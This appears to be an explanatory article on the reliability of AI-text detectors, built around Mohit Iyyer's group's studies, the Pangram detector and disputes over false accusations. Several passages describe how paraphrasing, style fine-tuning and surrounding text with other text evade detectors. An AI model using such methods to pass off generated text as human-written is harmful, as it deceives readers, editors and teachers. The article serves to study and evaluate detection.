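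A teacher also cannot easily get five expert opinions. The researchers paid about $2.80 per article per reader, including bonuses, and the readers got through 8 to 12 articles an hour. At those rates, a panel of five would cost about $1,400 for 100 essays and need about 50 hours of reading time. A teacher working alone is, at best, closer to a single expert. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, an average expert would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag about 50 of the others, so 37% of the flags would be wrong. EdTech Chronicle, a trade publication, reported the study as a sign that people "may not be useless after all". That is a fair description of a panel, but it would be risky for one teacher to rely on it.

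The clues also go out of date. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro are now old models. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, Reinhart, who researches the grammar of AI text, said that some patterns he found in earlier versions of ChatGPT had since shrunk or disappeared. People who use the newest models every day may learn new patterns as they appear, but the study did not follow its readers over time.

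### Why this fits with the 2023 result

The 2025 study does not overturn the DIPPER paper, because paraphrasing still defeated the same kind of detector. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, both statistical tests, caught nearly all the plain GPT-4o articles but only between 13% and 60% of the paraphrased ones, depending on the tool and setting.

The best commercial detectors had become much better. GPTZero detected 7% of unparaphrased GPT-3.5 text in the 2023 experiments, and two years later it detected all of GPT-4o's articles, paraphrased or not. The group also tested Pangram for the first time. Its makers trained this classifier in rounds, using synthetic text and human-written examples that are easy to mistake for AI.

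The attack was also different, and probably milder. DIPPER rewrote whole paragraphs, but in the 2025 study GPT-4o reworded its own articles one sentence at a time, which gave it another chance to add words it overuses. Experts mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for plain GPT-4o articles. Rewording also left the tidy structure and cheerful conclusions in place. The study did not test Pangram or the readers on text paraphrased by DIPPER, so it does not show that either could detect AI text after the original attack.

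Two other differences made the later task easier. The articles were about three times as long as the 300-token passages of 2023, which gave readers and detectors more text to judge. The newer generators were chatbots, whose training narrows the range of words they are likely to produce. Chang and colleagues had measured this in a Llama model, whose average uncertainty about the next token fell from 3.6 bits in the basic version to 1.6 bits in the chatbot version. Lower uncertainty makes an ordinary watermark harder to embed, but it probably also makes the text's style more recognisable.

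### Would more creative models be harder to detect?

Iyyer does not seem to have discussed the study of human readers in the press or on X. He came closest in a talk abstract from April 2025, where he recalled his earlier doubts about classifiers. In UMIACS's *Former CLIP Graduate Student Returns as Faculty Member* (July 2025), an interview with his institute at Maryland, he asked whether greater creativity in a model's words, content and structure would have "any implications on how detectable it is". He also asked whether language models could be made to write more like people.

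He did not answer these questions, but said his group was studying them. The same article says he hopes to make language models more creative and more human-like, so he has an interest in both sides of the problem. In the University of Maryland's *Mohit Iyyer Joins Computer Science Faculty as an Associate Professor*, he said he had "always been fascinated" by whether a computer can write an engaging story.

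In April 2026, his group published a partial answer in *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI fiction can be recognised from its storytelling alone, without its style. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions, such as how often the plot jumps in time, about every story, including its own. A classifier given only the 257 answers unrelated to style scored 93.2% on macro-F1, which averages performance on human and AI stories and is 100% when there are no errors.

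The AI stories tended to be tidy and explicit. The narrator spelled out the theme in 77% of them, compared with 52% of the human stories, and 79% had no subplots, compared with 57%. These traits remained after editing. When the researchers had Gemini remove clichés and purple prose from 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

Style was still the easier clue. Classifiers trained on the raw text scored above 99%, so detection in this experiment didn't require analysing plots. Plot analysis could still be useful because stylistic clues may disappear. Russell and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model to imitate human style cut the detection rate on creative writing from 97% to 3%. They expect plot and structure to be harder to disguise, because changing them means rewriting the story.

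That is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The human stories came from published anthologies, and their writers had never seen the prompts, so some of the gap may reflect professional selection and editing. The measurements also depend on a language model's reading of each story, although the model agreed well with human judges on a sample of 240 answers. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a later audit, cautions that the features filed under "Perspective" only partly capture what narrative theorists mean by voice and point of view. The editing test changed sentences but not plots. Iyyer had asked about a model that is more creative in structure as well as wording, and StoryScope did not test a model trained or told to vary its plots.

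## Does his newspaper study show that he now trusts detectors?

The study shows that Iyyer and his co-authors were willing to rely on one detector, Pangram, to count AI-written articles in bulk. They wrote that they were not judging individual articles, and the study does not show that he would trust a detector's verdict on a single writer.

The study is *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025). Jenna Russell, whom Iyyer advises, was the first author and Iyyer the senior author. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, the founders of Pangram, were also co-authors. The team posted the paper in October 2025 and published it at ACL in 2026.

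### What the study found

Between 15 June and 15 September 2025, the researchers collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers. They also collected 44,803 opinion pieces that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal had published since August 2022. Pangram labelled each article human-written, mixed or AI-generated, and the researchers counted mixed and AI-generated articles as AI use.

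| Group of articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All articles from summer 2025 | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the three national papers, summer 2025 | 0.7% |
| Opinion in the three national papers, summer 2025 | 4.6% |

The gap between large and small papers is less certain than it looks, because the researchers had circulation figures, mostly from 2019, for only 55% of the articles. When they averaged by newspaper instead of by article, the gap narrowed, with rates of 8.5% and 5.0%. Machine translation probably does not explain the high rate in other languages, because Pangram was less likely to flag 300 English articles after the researchers machine-translated them into 12 languages.

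In the opinion pages, guest contributors wrote most of the flagged pieces, and regular columnists wrote almost none. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were classed as "mixed", which the researchers describe as having some human-written segments and some AI-written ones. But according to their appendix, they also put articles in this group when Pangram had labelled them "possibly AI" or "likely AI", labels that suggest doubt more than shared authorship.

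The team read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see whether they disclosed AI use. Only seven did. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, and two had a public policy banning it. A missing disclosure is a failing only if the flag is correct, but at least one publisher's own notices support the detector. Pangram flagged 81% of weather stories from Advance Publications, and Press Gazette found a notice on one of the company's weather stories that "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft".

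The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found fabricated or incorrect claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. If the labels were random, the gap would not be that large.

### How the researchers checked Pangram's errors

Russell and colleagues cited two estimates of Pangram's false positive rate, the company's own 0.001% for news and 0.08% from Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago. They then tested Pangram themselves on opinion pieces published before December 2022. ChatGPT had only just come out, so nearly any flag had to be a mistake. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 pieces, or 0.10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.23%.

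Opinion pieces in three national papers are an imperfect guide to local news, but the team also chose ten reporters with at least three flagged articles each and ran Pangram on 20,132 articles from their careers. It flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, then 15.7% of their articles from 2023 and 40.4% from 2025. If Pangram were mistaking these reporters' style for AI, it should have flagged their old articles too.

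A comparison with GPTZero was less reassuring. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but on only 78% of 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues suggest that the two tools treat mixed text differently, but that explanation is weak because they had excluded articles that Pangram called mixed and counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts as AI. GPTZero may have missed more AI text than Pangram, as it did in the study of human readers. Even if GPTZero was right about every article that Pangram labelled AI-generated and it did not, the share of fully AI-generated articles would fall only from 5.2% to about 4.1%.

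### Why a good estimate can be weak proof

A detector's mistakes matter less when the aim is to estimate a total. If $q$ is the share of articles flagged, $f$ the false positive rate and $d$ the detection rate, the true share of articles with AI text is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

The table applies the formula to two of the study's flagged shares, with $f$ at 0.1%, as in the check on old opinion pieces, and $d$ at 95%. The value of $d$ is an assumption because nobody has measured it for newspapers.

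| Per 10,000 articles | All newspapers | News in the three national papers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 910 | 71 |
| Estimated to contain AI text, after correction | 948 | 64 |
| Human-written but flagged | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1% | 14% |

The corrected totals are close to the raw ones in both columns, so the detector is good enough for counting. But the formula gives only the number of wrong flags and doesn't show which ones are wrong. A flag on a national-paper reporter's article would be wrong about one time in seven, even though the detector wrongly flags only one human-written article in a thousand. Across the confidence interval for $f$, the share of wrong flags would range from 6% to 32%.

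A flag is much stronger evidence across all newspapers, but at this rate about 170 of the study's 17,059 flagged articles would still be wrongly flagged. An editor would need other evidence, such as drafts, notes or an admission, to know whether a particular reporter's article was one of them.

Russell and colleagues make the same distinction in a disclaimer on their first page: "We do not assert definitive authorship attributions for any article." They add that their results are not accusations of wrongdoing and that a "mixed" label cannot show what the AI contributed. But they depart from this elsewhere in the paper, where they state as fact that an advice column contained AI-generated replies and link individual articles to Pangram's results for them.

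### Pangram's ties to Iyyer's group

Pangram contributed people as well as software to the newspaper study. Besides Emi and Spero, two more co-authors, Destiny Akinode and Katherine Thai, are with the company, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, an article based partly on a Pangram news release. The researchers' acknowledgements credit the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and mention no funding from Pangram.

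Iyyer also worked with Pangram on Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), *EditLens*, a paper on measuring AI editing. He is the only one of its four authors without a Pangram affiliation. Emi co-authored a later paper from Iyyer's group, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text*, which thanks Pangram for a "credit award". According to that paper's reference list, Russell and Thai co-wrote Pangram's technical report on version 4 of its detector with five others. Pangram gives other academics similar help. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), by a group with ties to Cornell, thanks Pangram for free use of its detectors.

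These papers list no Pangram affiliation for Iyyer and mention no payment to him. But they show a continuing collaboration, so tests by people outside it should count for more when judging the detector. Pangram's *AI Detector* web page lists the University of Maryland among "third party researchers" who found its detector the most accurate, and links to the 2025 study of human readers. That study had no author from Pangram, so "third party" fits it better than it would fit the later joint papers.

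### Measuring how much AI changed

EditLens addresses the question of how much AI changed a text, which the "mixed" label leaves open. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix typos and someone who asks it to rewrite everything have both used AI, but most detectors can only give a yes-or-no result.

Thai and colleagues started with human-written texts from before 2022 and had three language models edit them, following instructions from a list of 303. They then measured how far each edited text $y$ had moved from its original $x$. One of their two measures was

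$$\Delta(x,y) = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(y)\big)$$

where $e$ is an embedding model like the one in PostMark. They trained a model to predict $\Delta$ from the edited text alone, since a teacher or editor rarely has the original. Three people who read a lot of AI text compared 100 pairs of edits, and their judgments of which text had more AI editing agreed moderately well with the measure.

EditLens distinguished human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the Pangram version of the time and 74.7% for GPTZero. These results came from the team's own test set, and EditLens did somewhat worse on emails and on text from a model it had not seen in training. On edits by Grammarly, a writing assistant, it gave its lowest scores to "Fix any mistakes" and much higher ones to "Make it more detailed". A college that allows proofreading but not ghostwriting could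 use such a score, but a tool that misclassifies about one text in ten can't settle a misconduct case. Thai and colleagues warn that EditLens's errors could lead to false accusations and "undue punishments".

Visokay, Pan and colleagues later ran a small public version of EditLens on more than five million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). For the period before ChatGPT, the share of pages it flagged was substantially higher than the researchers' corrected estimate. Very few pages from that period can have contained AI text, so some of the flags must have been mistakes, and a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The researchers could still use the detector to estimate how common AI text was, because they estimated its error rates for different kinds of page and corrected for them. They concluded that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated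 or AI-edited text in August 2026.

### Is Pangram accurate enough to judge one writer?

Outside tests suggest that the commercial detector rarely flags purely human writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but a test that small could easily miss a false positive rate of 1%. Jabarian and Imas measured a rate near zero and proposed that institutions decide the highest false positive rate they will accept, then set the detector's threshold to match.

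However, Pangram's false positive rate depends on which labels are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The "AI" label alone produced very few false positives, but the rate was much higher when "mixed" was also counted, as it is in the newspaper study.

A flag can also be technically correct and still mislead. *IdeaLens* (2026) combines 12 sets of human texts that AI had polished or paraphrased without changing the ideas. Pangram 4 labelled only 43.8% of these texts human. The other labels were not necessarily errors, since AI had changed the wording, but anyone who took them to mean that a chatbot had written the text from scratch would be wrong. The programmer Armin Ronacher similarly writes in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) that people who use a language model as a writing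 assistant often find that Pangram labels their posts 100% AI.

Pangram also misses some AI text, which matters more for estimates than for accusations. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs when the researchers extracted the text from PDF files.

In July 2026 a reader accused the writer Freddie deBoer of using AI in an old essay, which he denies. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words 100% AI-written, but labelled the full essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human-written. It gave both verdicts with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled them human-written. He also found that he could change the verdict on a passage by surrounding it with other text.

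DeBoer's test cannot show how often this happens. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 100 of every million human texts, and the people affected are the ones most likely to write about it. But his case shows that the result can depend on which part of a text somebody submits. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 passages of 300 words, so an accuser who tests each one has about 16 chances of a false flag.

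Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly on short texts (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). That may explain the verdict on deBoer's 300 words, but not why Pangram reported high confidence in it.

In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender objected to how people interpret accuracy figures. She wrote it after a public accusation that AI had written the story that won that year's Caine Prize for African Writing. She explained that accuracy is an average over a set of test texts, so it depends on the mix of human and AI texts in the set. Readers need both the false positive rate and the share of AI texts missed, but Pangram's case studies often give only one. She also placed the dispute in a longer history of Black authors having to prove their credibility.

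Bender is right that an average does not settle a single case. A writer may belong to a group that the test texts barely represent, as did the language learners whose essays detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written in 2023. She is less persuasive when she calls it suspicious that Pangram reported no false positives on 25,996 student essays. Ronacher gives the company's claimed false positive rate as 0.0041%. At that rate, one would expect about one false positive in that many essays, so zero is unremarkable. Her other concern, that test essays may have been in the training data, is harder to dismiss.

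In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (2026), Jack Whitcomb defends Pangram against the charge of bias by citing a test of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, and flags became common only in 2025 and 2026. This is good evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely mistake careful African English for AI text, but weaker evidence about any one author, because 150 articles is a small sample.

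An editor can find detectors useful without treating them as proof. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that some detectors could help overwhelmed editors manage submissions if people check the results, though he does not screen manuscripts with them. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. An honest writer can lose work through even a quiet rejection, but a public charge of fraud does more damage.

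### What Iyyer has said himself

Iyyer's quoted comments on the newspaper study concern journalism, not whether detectors can be trusted. He told Maryland Today that readers generally cannot know whether a person or AI wrote a news or opinion piece. "It makes it hard to trust the factuality of the content," he said, because chatbots often get facts wrong or make things up. Pangram's founders also commented, and Emi called the gap between large and small papers "worrying".

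Iyyer appears to have written no original posts on X in 2025 or 2026 assessing AI-text detectors. The best recent evidence of his views is the November 2026 paper by Desai and colleagues, which states views he shares with 11 co-authors. They write that when teachers grade essays or judges award book prizes, falsely accusing a person is "far worse than not labeling AI text". They argue that any serious detector needs a false positive rate close to zero.

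They believe that some tools now meet that standard. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model from Google, flagged one. Both caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. (The same paper shows that models can often name the human author of an unsigned text, including 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews.)

The paper is also where the group comes closest to endorsing a check on a single text. In May 2026, critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether AI had written a story in a prize competition. Desai and colleagues reply that Granta "was not naive, but just a few months early". They are making a claim about what models can now do, and they do not say that an editor should punish a writer based on such an answer. They note that the writer was cleared of misconduct and won the overall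 prize.
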